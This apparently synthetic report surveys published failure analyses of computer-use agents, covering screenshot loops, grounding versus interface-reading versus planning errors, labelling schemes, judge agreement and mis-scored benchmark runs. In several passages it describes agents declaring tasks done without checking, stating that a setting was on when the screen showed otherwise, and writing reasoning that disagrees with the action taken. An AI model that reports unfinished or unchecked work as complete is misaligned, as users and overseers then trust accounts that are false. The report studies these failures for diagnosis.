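# Published error analyses of computer-use agents that act on misread controls

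## How a computer-use agent reads a screen and acts on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing, dragging and scrolling as a person would. The user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to file an expense claim or change a setting, and the agent works through the program's windows until it reports that the task is finished or reaches its step limit. Most agents run on a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. Some operate desktop computers, and others operate web browsers or phones.

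Researchers who study these agents' failures usually read the step-by-step record of a run, called a trajectory, and name the cause: the click missed its target, the agent misread a control, or the plan was wrong. The causes need different repairs, since more accurate clicking does not help an agent that has mistaken one button for another. Few studies directly count how often an agent that misreads a control tries it out, writes that it is unsure or asks the user before acting on it, and how often it simply clicks. Much of the evidence on this is indirect.

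Two test suites for desktop agents recur in this work. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set agents 369 tasks in real applications on Ubuntu and scored the results with scripts that inspect the machine's final state. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) instead used 108 long workflows, with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person.

### The loop

A computer-use agent receives the screen as a series of screenshots. At each step, the surrounding software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's instruction and a short history of the run. The model writes out some reasoning, chooses a control and gives a command, such as a left click 612 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 388 from the top. The software carries out the command, and the next screenshot shows the result.

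Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, write the step as two draws from probability distributions. Without the memory of earlier runs that their own system adds, it looks like this:

aₜ ~ π(· | I, hₜ, oₜ)  and then  oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | oₜ, aₜ)

Here, I is the instruction, oₜ the current screenshot, aₜ the action and hₜ the history, which holds at most the three latest pairs of screenshot and action. The policy π is the model. P is what the computer does in response, which the agent does not know in advance. The trajectory is the whole sequence from o₀ and a₀ to the last screenshot. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of phone agents, adds a term cₜ for the model's written reasoning, so the model produces a pair (cₜ, aₜ) at each step.

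An agent that keeps only three pairs can no longer see the screenshot on which it misread a control four steps earlier. Dong and colleagues report that, among the phone agents they tested, AgentCPM-GUI receives no history, while GUI-Owl compresses it.

Not every agent looks at the screen after each action. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the model Claude Opus 4.8 could bundle several commands into one step, and it averaged 481.8 commands over 103 steps per task, or between four and five commands for every look at the screen. If the first click in a bundle opens the wrong dialog, the model has already written the clicks that follow. Even a single click can come too late. One booking task in the same suite has a promotional pop-up that keeps moving, so its close button has moved by the time the click arrives.

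### What goes in and what comes out

A screenshot is a grid of pixels, 1920 by 1080 in the default set-up of Xie and colleagues, and the model has to work out from the picture where each button is and what it does. Many programs also expose an accessibility tree, a structured list of controls intended for screen readers and other assistive technology. Each entry gives an element's role (such as button, checkbox or paragraph), its state (such as checked or unchecked) and its position. An agent that reads the tree gets names and coordinates as text.

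The tree also has drawbacks. Some programs support it poorly. In raw form it can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so Xie and colleagues filtered out most elements and kept five fields for each of the rest: tag, name, text, position and size. These fields don't include whether a box is checked, so an agent working from them alone would need another way to find out whether a setting was already on.

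Set-of-Marks, a technique that falls between the two kinds of input, draws a numbered box around each control in the screenshot, and the model answers with a number instead of coordinates. This should remove most of the aiming problem, but the model still has to choose the right control. In the OSWorld tests, GPT-4V did no better with Set-of-Marks than with a plain screenshot plus the tree. Xie and colleagues suspected that dense screens such as spreadsheets produce too many marks. The agents tested by Choi and colleagues and in *OSWorld 2.0* received screenshots without the tree.

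An OSWorld agent acts by writing short lines of Python that move the mouse and press keys. It can click at a point, drag, scroll, type text or press a key combination. It can also move the pointer without clicking, which in many programs brings up a short description of the control underneath. It has three special commands: WAIT, DONE when the agent judges the task complete, and FAIL when it judges the task impossible. It has no command for asking the user a question, but *OSWorld 2.0* adds one, ASK_USER, which reaches a simulated user, a language model that answers from a limited set of facts about the task.

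### One setting, three ways to get it wrong

In an invented example, a user wants a text editor to save work automatically, and the Preferences dialog is already open. It contains two empty checkboxes, "Save automatically every 10 minutes" and, just below, "Keep a backup copy when saving", with OK and Cancel buttons underneath. A successful run needs three steps. First, the agent writes that it will tick the automatic-saving box and clicks at (612, 388), and the new screenshot shows a tick there. It then clicks OK, and the dialog closes. Finally, it issues DONE.

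Now suppose the agent writes the same sentence about the automatic-saving box but gives the coordinates (612, 420), which lie on the backup box. This is a grounding error, because the agent intended to click the right control but clicked another one.

The agent might also mistake "Keep a backup copy when saving" for the setting the user asked for and click accurately on the wrong control. This is an interface-reading error, a term that also covers mistakes about the state of the screen. For example, if the automatic-saving box were already ticked but the agent read it as empty, an accurate click would turn the feature off.

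An agent can read a dialog correctly and still make a planning error. For example, it might tick the correct box and then issue DONE without pressing OK, so the editor never applies the setting.

Whether the agent misses its click or misreads the label, the screen ends up the same, with the backup box ticked. Readers can distinguish the two errors only by the agent's written reasoning, so Choi and colleagues call a failure a grounding error only if that reasoning names the right target.

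The same patterns appear in real runs. Choi and colleagues illustrate one agent that entered a formula in a spreadsheet's Total Hours column instead of Total Earned, and another that chose the correct menu item but clicked slightly beside it. They also show hidden controls, which the invented dialog lacks and which stay out of sight until another action reveals them. One agent had to create a folder through an operation that was not visible on the screen, and it pressed a keyboard shortcut that only shows or hides the browser's bookmarks bar.

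### When a wrong action counts as decisive

Agents can make the same error for the same reason but differ in whether they looked for information first. One might hover over both checkboxes before ticking the wrong one, while another ticks it at once. This report calls a wrong action a decisive wrong action if it meets three observable criteria: the trajectory shows no exploratory action before it, the agent's stated reasoning contains no doubt about the choice, and the agent has made no clarification request, meaning a question to the user before going on. An exploratory action is a low-effort step taken to learn what a control does, such as hovering, opening a menu or reading a help page. This definition is not a standard measure in the field, so published figures have to be fitted to it, usually one criterion at a time.

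In the invented task, the agent that mistook the backup box for the automatic saving box acted decisively if it wrote "I will turn on automatic saving" and clicked. It did not act decisively if it first hovered over the label, wrote that either box might be the right one, or asked the user which one was meant. An agent that reads the dialog correctly but misses its click can also show all three marks of decisive action. The marks describe the agent's conduct, so an analysis also has to consider the cause of the error.

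One borderline case is a task that Choi and colleagues describe, in which the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to the first slide in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress. The transition settings sit behind an icon in the right-hand sidebar. The agent instead sent commands to open the Slide menu at the top, move the pointer and click on a presumed entry, which it marked in a code comment with the word "likely". Opening a menu is normally exploration, but the agent took no new screenshot before clicking the entry, so it could learn nothing from the open menu. It did express doubt in writing with the word "likely", so by the definition above the action was wrong but not decisive. A reader who skipped the code comments would have classed it as decisive.

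Agents in the original OSWorld have no command for asking questions, so the absence of questions there is no evidence about their readiness to ask. OSWorld 2.0 adds that option, so when an agent doesn't use it, that is some evidence about its readiness to ask.

The mark that concerns doubt needs the most care. Stated reasoning is only what the agent wrote. A model may waver between two controls and write a sentence that mentions one, and nothing in the trajectory would show it. Dong and colleagues did not measure certainty, but they did test how well the written reasoning and the action agree. They took recorded phone tasks in which each step has a known correct action and scored every step twice. Exact Match (EM) is 1 if the agent's action equals the correct one, in type and in all details. Ground-Truth Alignment (GTA) is 1 if the action that the reasoning implies equals the correct one.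 Two kinds of disagreement follow:

Execution gap = share of steps with GTA = 1 and EM = 0

Reasoning gap = share of steps with GTA = 0 and EM = 1

The missed click in the Preferences dialog would fall into the execution gap. If an agent reasoned that it should click the backup box but then clicked the automatic-saving box, that would fall into the reasoning gap. Dong and colleagues found that both gaps were widespread across three families of phone agents and three sets of tasks, and that the execution gap was more frequent. Larger models had less overall disagreement, but even the largest still had sizable execution gaps.

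The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. The researchers used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a model from one of the three families under test, to infer the action implied by free-form reasoning. They checked its output against human labels on a sample of 1,800 steps, but discarded every step on which the two annotators disagreed or one of them could not decide, so the check covers the clearer cases. Scoring against a single recorded action can also count a valid alternative route as an error. Xie and colleagues raise this objection to earlier test sets built from recorded demonstrations.

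Still, if an agent's reasoning can identify one control while its action goes to another, a lack of hedging in that reasoning is weak evidence that the model was certain. Calling a wrong action "decisive" therefore describes only the record. The record still matters because a supervising user has little else to go on. Dong and colleagues warn that users who rely on plausible-looking reasoning may unknowingly authorise a harmful action.

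## How failed runs are sorted into grounding, interface and planning errors

A failure breakdown is a published count of failed runs, or of single wrong actions, sorted by cause. Researchers usually start from runs that a benchmark's scoring script marked as failed. A labeller, either a person or a language model (an LLM judge), reads each trajectory, looks for the mistake that made the run fail, and picks a category from a written list. The researchers then count the labels and divide by the number of runs or actions.

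Each step of the sorting involves choices that affect the totals. Choi and colleagues used an LLM judge for the whole process. *CUADebug*, an anonymous conference submission, used six trained researchers. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had both models and people label failed runs, and first asked them whether the agent had failed at all. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step of a run for progress instead of naming causes.

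| Study | Who labels | What gets a label | Labels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | One LLM judge | A whole task, or a single action in recorded runs | Several causes |
| *CUADebug* | Six researchers | A whole run, at its root-cause step | One cause |
| Dong, Ma and colleagues | Two LLM judges and two human groups | A whole run | One cause |
| Wang and colleagues | An annotator and a reviewer | Every step | Four labels on progress, none on cause |

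The four schemes can help establish why an action was wrong, but not how decisively the agent took it. None has a label for whether the agent explored, expressed doubt or asked the user before acting.

### Four causes and a strict rule for grounding

Choi and colleagues divide failures by the stage at which the agent went wrong:

- Cognitive failure: the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or the condition for success, assumes that a failed action worked, or stops too early.
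- Visual state misunderstanding: the agent misreads the visible screen, for instance by taking a closed dialog for an open one.
- Hidden operation blindness: the correct action needs a hidden control, such as an entry in a context menu, and the agent doesn't get to it.
- Grounding error: the agent intends the correct visible target and chooses a suitable type of action, but the click or drag misses.

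A failure is labeled a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning names the correct target. If the agent meant to click the wrong control, the failure counts as a cognitive failure or visual state misunderstanding. The grounding count therefore depends on what the agent writes, and *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, a study of phone agents, found that written reasoning and actions often disagree.

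The judge's instructions allow either of the two remaining labels for an agent that reasons about the wrong element. Visual state misunderstanding requires evidence that the agent misperceived the screen. An agent that reads "Keep a backup copy when saving" word for word, but takes it to mean automatic saving, has seen the screen correctly. It has misread the interface, but a judge could reasonably label the error a cognitive failure. The share of visual state misunderstanding is therefore an incomplete count of misread controls.

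The judge's instructions extend hidden operation blindness to operations behind Save As, Export, Preferences or Format Cells, and to agents that find such a path but cannot navigate it. This makes the category broad, since many ordinary office tasks use one of these dialogs.

The judge runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and works through a folder of results, including the instruction, the model's raw output, the actions, the screenshots and the final scores. If another detector has already assigned a cause, Choi and colleagues tell the judge to treat it only as a pointer and to base its own label on the evidence in the run. On OSWorld and on WebForge, a set of browser tasks, the judge labels whole tasks and counts each category at most once per task, so ten missed clicks in a run add no more to the total than one. On AgentNetBench, which pairs recorded screenshots with known correct actions,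 it labels single actions. An agent can't go off course over many steps there, because the next screenshot comes from the recording whatever the agent does.

The percentages are shares of all tasks, including those where the agent succeeded. The 27.5% grounding figure on OSWorld represents 87 of 316 tasks, or about a third of the failures, since the agent succeeded on 18.3% of tasks. The four OSWorld shares add up to roughly 250%, so an average failed task carries about three of the four labels. Because the labels overlap so much, the figures show which mistakes occur in failed runs but give little help in deciding which mattered most.

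Choi and colleagues report no comparison between the judge's labels and human ones.

### One label for the earliest mistake

The annotators in *CUADebug* had to assign a single cause to each of 184 failed OSWorld runs (125 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 29 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 from Qwen 3.5). For each run, they confirmed what was wrong at the end, then worked backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake rather than carrying over an earlier one. They recorded that step, a category, the evidence, what the agent should have done and how confident they were.

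One run shows why they worked backwards. The agent had to total monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart, but its chart had points and no lines. At step 21 it had written that the "Points and Lines" type was already selected, although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. Two annotators independently chose that step and labeled it misrecognition. Someone who saw only the finished chart might have concluded that the agent did not know what a line chart was.

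The scheme sorts failures into four families with 29 subtypes in total. Perception (P) covers misunderstanding what is visible. Grounding and interaction (G) covers cases where the agent knows the intended operation but performs it on the wrong target or in the wrong way, such as single-clicking when a double click is needed. Task reasoning and control (R) covers bad plans, forgotten constraints and misjudged progress. External and system causes (S) cover crashes, pop-up system dialogs, step limits and faulty scoring.

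Failures involving off-screen, hidden or disabled targets are a subtype of G, the grounding family, rather than a family of their own. Choi and colleagues illustrate hidden operation blindness with an agent that failed to find the "dissolve" transition behind a sidebar icon. An annotator could assign this failure to G, or to R if they blamed the agent's plan. A simple missed click could also go in either family, because G has a subtype for wrong coordinates and R has one for actions that do not match the agent's stated reasoning.

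The annotators put 110 of the 184 runs (59.8%) under reasoning and control, 36 (19.6%) under perception, 25 (13.6%) under grounding and interaction, and 13 (7.1%) under external causes. More than one person labelled each run, and they settled disagreements by discussion, but *CUADebug* doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand. Their labelling tool also showed an automatic debugger's proposed diagnosis, which may have made some of them more likely to choose it.

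That debugger uses a language model to do the same job. It inspects chosen steps with screenshots from before and after the action, then names a cause. On the Claude runs, with three different models behind it, it matched the error family that people had assigned in 53.8% to 61.3% of cases and the subtype in 31.4% to 37.1%. It matched both the subtype and the exact step in at most 19.6%. A simpler version, which read the whole run in one pass, matched the family in 44.4% to 51.0%.

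The debugger's agreement with the annotators looks worse when compared with a simple baseline. Annotators gave the reasoning label to 76 of the 125 Claude runs, so a program that always answered "reasoning" would match the annotators' error family in 60.8% of them. The comparison is rough because the draft is unfinished and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. It mentions both 184 and 204 labels, and a separate chart implies better agreement between the debugger and the annotators. Still, the result is reason to be cautious about any breakdown that relies on an LLM judge alone, including the one by Choi and colleagues.

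*CUADebug* also tested whether a model could develop the categories itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro read failed runs one at a time without a starting list, and could reuse, add, rename, split or merge categories. The researchers repeated this with the runs in four different orders. No two of the resulting lists shared a subtype name. In the longest attempt, the model had 40 subtypes after 144 runs and was still adding more. When another model translated the lists into the human scheme, each list covered only 15% to 28% of the human subtypes. The lists overlapped more in meaning than in wording, but the order of the runs still affected which categories the model produced.

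### An invented run under two schemes

Suppose again that the user wants the text editor to save automatically. The Preferences dialog is open, and both checkboxes are empty. The agent makes three mistakes.

| Step | What happens | Choi and colleagues | *CUADebug* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent writes that it will tick the automatic-saving box, but its click lands on the backup box | Grounding error | Grounding and interaction |
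| 2 | The new screenshot shows a tick beside the backup option, and the agent writes that automatic saving is on | Visual state misunderstanding | No further label |
| 3 | The agent issues DONE without pressing OK | Cognitive failure | No further label |

If a benchmark consisted entirely of such runs, a researcher using the four-way taxonomy would report grounding errors, visual state misunderstanding and cognitive failure in 100% of them. A researcher using the earliest-mistake rule would classify 100% of the runs as grounding and interaction errors, and none as perception or reasoning errors. Depending on which report they read, readers would conclude that these agents constantly misread the screen or that they never do.

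Neither counting every mistake nor naming only the earliest fully settles what to repair. The first method gives equal weight to a mistake that ruined the run and one made after the run had already failed. The second suggests that more accurate clicking would have saved the run, but here the agent would still have ended the task without pressing OK.

In one experiment, *CUADebug* restarted failed Claude 4.5 Sonnet runs just before the step that people had identified as the root cause, and gave the agent those people's evidence and correction. An automatic check found that the agent avoided the original mistake in 72 runs. In 43 of those, it then made a new critical error. Sorting failures by their earliest mistake can therefore show accurately where runs first went wrong, but overstate how many would succeed if only that mistake were fixed.

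### What researchers mean by grounding

In the invented run, the agent first misses the control it meant to click, which is a grounding error under both schemes. It later chooses the wrong control to click, and the schemes classify that error differently.

An agent may mistake "Keep a backup copy when saving" for the automatic-saving option and click exactly where it intended. Choi and colleagues would not class this as a grounding error, because the agent's reasoning names the wrong target. *CUADebug* would most naturally class it as a perception error, a category that includes content the agent sees correctly but misinterprets. Dong, Ma and colleagues could count it as grounding, because they define a grounding failure as choosing the wrong coordinates or the wrong control when the agent's intent was plausible. The meaning of a low grounding share therefore depends on whether the category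 includes confused controls or only missed clicks.

The wider usage of "grounding" comes from an older idea of matching a description to a place on the screen. Two helper tools in *CUADebug* work this way. One takes a phrase and returns a box around the matching text, and the other takes a description of an intended action and returns pixel coordinates. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this ability on still screenshots of dense professional software. A model can fail such a test by picking the wrong icon or by pointing just beside the right one, so the score alone cannot distinguish an interface-reading error from a missed click.

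"Grounding" can also mean basing a claim on facts. *CUADebug* requires "grounded evidence" for each diagnosis, meaning that the annotator must cite something concrete in the run, such as a selected element or an error message. None of the four studies has a category for agent errors in this kind of grounding.

### Runs that failed only on paper

Sorting failed runs by type of error assumes that the agent did fail. Dong, Ma and colleagues checked that assumption on 150 public runs recorded as FAIL. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from four sets of web tasks: WebArena, which uses self-hosted sites such as shops and forums; VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images; WorkArena, which covers office work in the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web. They chose the runs by a fixed random procedure that spread the sample across agents and,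 for OSWorld, across applications.

A labeller first decided whether the run was a genuine failure, a success that the scoring script had wrongly rejected, a broken task that no agent could have completed, or unclear. The labeller then assigned a cause only to genuine failures, choosing the earliest error that made the run unsuccessful, even if a later symptom was more noticeable.

Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. They differed on the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74, along with 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Where the two groups agreed on any of these 104 runs, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. For the other 46 runs, the researchers kept the label on which the two models agreed.

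They found that 23 of the 150 FAIL verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of those runs the script had rejected a valid result, and in the other seven the task was broken. Another five verdicts remained unclear. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The rate of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 runs on WorkArena to five of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench, but these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how often a script passes a run that should have failed.

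When a successful run is wrongly scored as a failure, the labeller will still look for a mistake in it. Choi and colleagues tell their judge to label every task that scores below the success threshold, and they have no category for faulty scoring, so a successful run could be counted as an agent error. *CUADebug* includes faulty scoring among its external causes.

Among the 122 genuine failures, the causes were as follows.

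| Group | Causes within it | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 36 repeated an action that had no effect, 8 stopped too early, 4 missed or botched a check | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and specification | 20 repeated a failing plan, 18 broke the task's terms, 5 relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | 9 chose the wrong coordinates or control, 6 used a tool wrongly, 2 lost track of earlier information | 17 | 13.9% |
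| Ambiguous | The evidence did not settle the group | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other | Outside the three groups | 6 | 4.9% |

Verification and planning together account for 91 of the 122 failures, over five times as many as execution and grounding. This is good evidence that missed clicks were rarely the earliest decisive failure as the researchers defined it. It is much weaker evidence about misread controls, because the scheme has no group for perception. If an agent misunderstood a button, the run might be counted as one of the nine grounding failures, as reliance on a nonexistent feature, or as a faulty check.

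Which cause ranks largest also depends heavily on how the researchers define the categories. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page stayed the same. Dong, Ma and colleagues count this as a failure to notice feedback, but Choi and colleagues' instructions to their judge give repeated clicks on the correct target, with no change on the screen, as an example of a grounding error. If the agent chose the correct target in all 36 runs classed as failures to notice feedback, moving them would raise execution and grounding from 13.9% to 43.4% and make it the largest group. Some of the 36 probably don't meet that condition, but the ranking is still less certain than the gap between the groups suggests.

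### Agreement on verdicts and on causes

Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here, pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two LLM judges in the audit gave the same verdict on 92.7% of runs, but their kappa was 0.71. Most runs were genuine failures and both judges usually labelled them that way, so they would have agreed on about three-quarters of the runs by chance.

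The two judges' kappa fell to 0.41 on the cause of failure, even though they used the same codebook and evidence. They disagreed about the verdict in only about 11 runs, but in about 63 others they agreed on the verdict and named different causes.

The two human groups also disagreed on some of the 104 shared runs, with a kappa of 0.59. Agreement between a human group and a model was lower, from 0.19 to 0.32. These runs include every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher in an ordinary sample. The share of wrong FAIL verdicts in this set ranged from 7.7% by Claude's labels to 20.2% by those of one human group.

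When Dong, Ma and colleagues removed two judges' access to screenshots, one judge changed 12 verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of wrongly rejected successes they detected fell from 14 to 8 for one judge and from 10 to 6 for the other. A labeller who has only the agent's text must rely on the agent's account of the screen, which is wrong when the agent has misread it.

### Labelling every step

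Wang and colleagues got much higher agreement by asking narrower questions. Their benchmark has 305 long tasks. A language model divided these into 2,814 subgoals, which people then corrected. The agent must complete the subgoals in a fixed order. Annotators went through each run step by step, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task.

Annotators answered four questions about each step, in order: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment, whether the step made observable progress, and whether it completed the subgoal for the first time. For example, suppose the agent has to add a slide at the end of a presentation and clicks the New Slide button. The annotator marks adding the slide as the target subgoal and as feasible. If the click creates the slide in the right place, the step counts as both progress and completion.

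A reviewer labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's answers, then compared the two sets of labels and commented. A run with disagreement on more than 5% of its steps went back for rework. Kappa, calculated from the labels made before this comparison, was 0.987 for the target, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion.

Part of this agreement follows from the rules. An annotator who marks a subgoal as infeasible must also answer No on progress and completion, and the target can only stay the same or move to the next subgoal. The questions are also easier than the ones in the audit, because an annotator can see whether a slide has appeared but has to infer why an agent failed to add one. The figures show that people can label what happened at each step very consistently, but not that they would agree as well on causes.

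The progress label requires a meaningful advance towards the subgoal, so exploratory checks usually don't qualify unless they reveal something that changes what the agent does next. An agent that hovers over a button to learn its function may therefore receive the same No as one that clicks at random. Wang and colleagues use the label to compare clicks with other types of action, and a low rate of progress in that comparison can partly reflect sensible caution.

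They also tested whether LLM judges could replace the annotators, scoring them by macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that answer that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The table shows the results for the judge with the best average, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

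| Question | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is it feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent is trying to do and whether it has done it. It is weaker at judging feasibility, where it answered No in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. Even if all its No answers had been correct, it would have found only a third of the infeasible cases, and its macro-F1 could not have exceeded about 72. More reasoning did not help, as the same model answered No in 9.7% of cases and scored 67.5 with reasoning switched off.

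Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, and give the example of an option that might be in a submenu nobody has opened yet. People face the same uncertainty and still score 91.6, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap. Their example is also the most important case for hidden controls, because the agent failed to find the option only if it exists. A judge that tends to assume it exists will record agents as missing controls that the software doesn't have.

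## What share of failures each kind of error accounts for

Published figures for missed clicks and similar slips range from 3.2% of failures for a phone agent to 70.0% of tasks for a web agent. In most breakdowns, planning or reasoning errors are the largest category, but researchers define those categories broadly enough to include ignorance of the software and, in some cases, failure to find a control. The figures vary partly because researchers counted differently and partly because platforms and agents differ.

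Three of the breakdowns compared here come from Choi and colleagues, all for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The others come from four studies in which people labelled the failures. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model further on five desktop programs and sorted the remaining failures. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 440 desktop tasks and labelled 80 failed runs drawn at random. In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected phone tasks from 28 people aged 59 to 84 and labelled every failure by the phone agent AutoGLM on the 130 tasks it attempted in live apps. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gathered runs from four platforms to test how well AI models judge them, and had people label the causes of the failed runs.

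| Study | Platform | Model | Failures | What gets a label | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld | Ubuntu desktop | GPT-5.4-mini | About 258 of 316 tasks | Whole task, several labels | Of all tasks: cognitive 82.6%, visual state 73.1%, hidden operation 67.1%, grounding 27.5% |
| Choi and colleagues, WebForge | Web | GPT-5.4-mini | 49 of 50 tasks | Whole task, several labels | Of all tasks: grounding 70.0%, hidden operation 8.0% |
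| Choi and colleagues, AgentNetBench | Recorded screens | GPT-5.4-mini | About 74% of actions | Single action, several labels | Of all actions: visual state 45.1% |
| Xue and colleagues | Desktop, six programs | Qwen3-VL-8B after further training | About 270 | Whole run, one cause | Knowledge and planning 37%, premature termination 30.4%, visual grounding 11.9%, repeated actions 11.5%, misunderstood task 7.0%, other 2.2% |
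| Zhou and colleagues | Ubuntu desktop, 18 programs | GPT-5.4 | 80, sampled | Whole run, one cause | Workflow execution 61.3%, navigation and control discovery 38.7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Android phone | AutoGLM | 63 | Whole run, one cause | Intent or capability limits 57.1%, planning and state tracking 33.3%, device environment 6.4%, visual or action execution 3.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Web, Android, Ubuntu, Windows | Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen agents | 579 | Whole run, several labels | Reasoning and planning 86% |

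The failure counts for Choi and colleagues follow from the agent's success rates. The figure of 270 failures for Xue and colleagues is an estimate. Their reported success rates imply about 271 failures in one pass over their 376 test tasks, and their percentages fit a total of 270.

### Shares of tasks, actions and failures

Choi and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all tasks, while the other studies report it as a share of failures. As shares of failures, their OSWorld figures rise from 73.1% to about 89% for visual state misunderstanding and from 67.1% to about 82% for hidden operation blindness.

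The cognitive share cannot be converted in the same way, because the judge gave that label to 82.6% of tasks and the agent's success rate of 18.3% leaves only 81.7% as failures. The mismatch probably arises because the judge counts a half-finished task as failed, while the success rate gives it partial credit. In effect, the judge found a cognitive failure in practically every failed task, so the label does little to distinguish one failure from another. The 82.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that thinking, rather than seeing or clicking, holds this agent back.

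Choi and colleagues call hidden operation blindness the dominant failure on OSWorld, although two of the four shares are higher. Their figures better support the narrower claim that this failure is more common in desktop software than on the web. The same model, labelled by the same judge, had this failure on 67.1% of OSWorld tasks and 8.0% of WebForge tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to desktop programs' heavy use of menus, ribbons and keyboard shortcuts, whereas web pages usually show their controls directly.

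The unit of labelling can reverse a comparison. At 45.1%, visual state misunderstanding looks less common on AgentNetBench than on OSWorld, but the AgentNetBench figure is a share of single actions. Suppose each action carries an independent chance p that the agent misreads the screen. The chance of at least one misreading in a run of n actions is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The AgentNetBench figure probably can't be taken at face value, because scoring against recorded actions can penalise a valid alternative route. If it could, it would be the more alarming figure, because with p = 0.451 a run of ten actions would contain a misreading more than 99% of the time.

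Error shares also change when researchers keep the same model but change the system around it. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a memory of full screenshots from earlier runs. Its success rate on OSWorld rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.4%, but hidden operation blindness rose from 67.1% to 78.8% of tasks and grounding error from 27.5% to 36.1%. They suspect that the extra screenshots showed the model too many irrelevant controls.

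They then replaced the full screenshots with small crops around the relevant control, retrieved only crops that matched the current subtask, and added a detector that blocks an action if the run seems to have gone wrong. Success reached 27.2%. Visual state misunderstanding fell from 73.1% to 32.3% of all tasks, and from 89% to 44% of failed tasks, while grounding error fell only from 34% to 31% of failed tasks. A failure breakdown therefore depends on the model's memory, history and checks as well as the model itself, and may not hold for the same model in another product.

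### What the planning categories contain

Xue and colleagues attribute 37% of failures to knowledge and planning, while Sun and colleagues tag 86% with reasoning and planning errors. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from how each study defines its categories. Sun and colleagues include missing knowledge of the software, stopping too early and repeating the same action under reasoning and planning, but Xue and colleagues count early stopping and repetition separately. Adding those two categories to Xue and colleagues' 37% gives 78.9%, and adding misunderstood instructions as well gives 85.9%. The totals are still not directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues allow several tags per run.

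If 86% of the 579 failed runs contain a reasoning or planning error, then a missed click, a misread screen or a forgotten fact can be the only tagged error in at most 14%, or about 81 runs. These errors could still be common alongside reasoning or planning errors, because a run can have more than one tag.

Both planning categories can include errors in reading the interface. Xue and colleagues' category covers an agent that doesn't know which controls a program offers or what they do, as well as one that can't make a multi-step plan. The agent that mistook the backup option for automatic saving in the invented Preferences dialog could therefore fall under knowledge and planning. Sun and colleagues' planning category requires that the agent perceived the screen correctly, which that agent did. Xue and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that low-level perception is not the main bottleneck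 for their agent, but they don't show that the agent understood the controls it perceived.

Premature termination, which accounts for 30.4% of failures, is the category closest to acting decisively. Xue and colleagues use it for an agent that declares success without checking that the result meets the task. It is at best a proxy for decisiveness, since it concerns only the last step of a run. An agent that stopped too soon may have hovered over every button and read the help pages first, or it may have guessed throughout.

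Zhou and colleagues use categories that relate more closely to finding and understanding controls. They label a run as a navigation and control discovery failure when the agent cannot find the right path through menus, tabs and dialogs, or applies an action to the wrong control. They label it as a workflow execution failure when the agent performs steps in the wrong order, leaves out a confirmation or stops early. They describe a missing final check as a third pattern but count it under whichever of the other two it accompanied.

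By this count, control discovery was the main cause in 31 of 80 failures. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 29% to 50%. The category also includes both hidden and misread controls, and possibly missed clicks, since the scheme has no separate category for a click that lands beside its target. Zhou and colleagues treat the split as coarse. An agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the workflow, or fail to finish the workflow because it never finds the menu.

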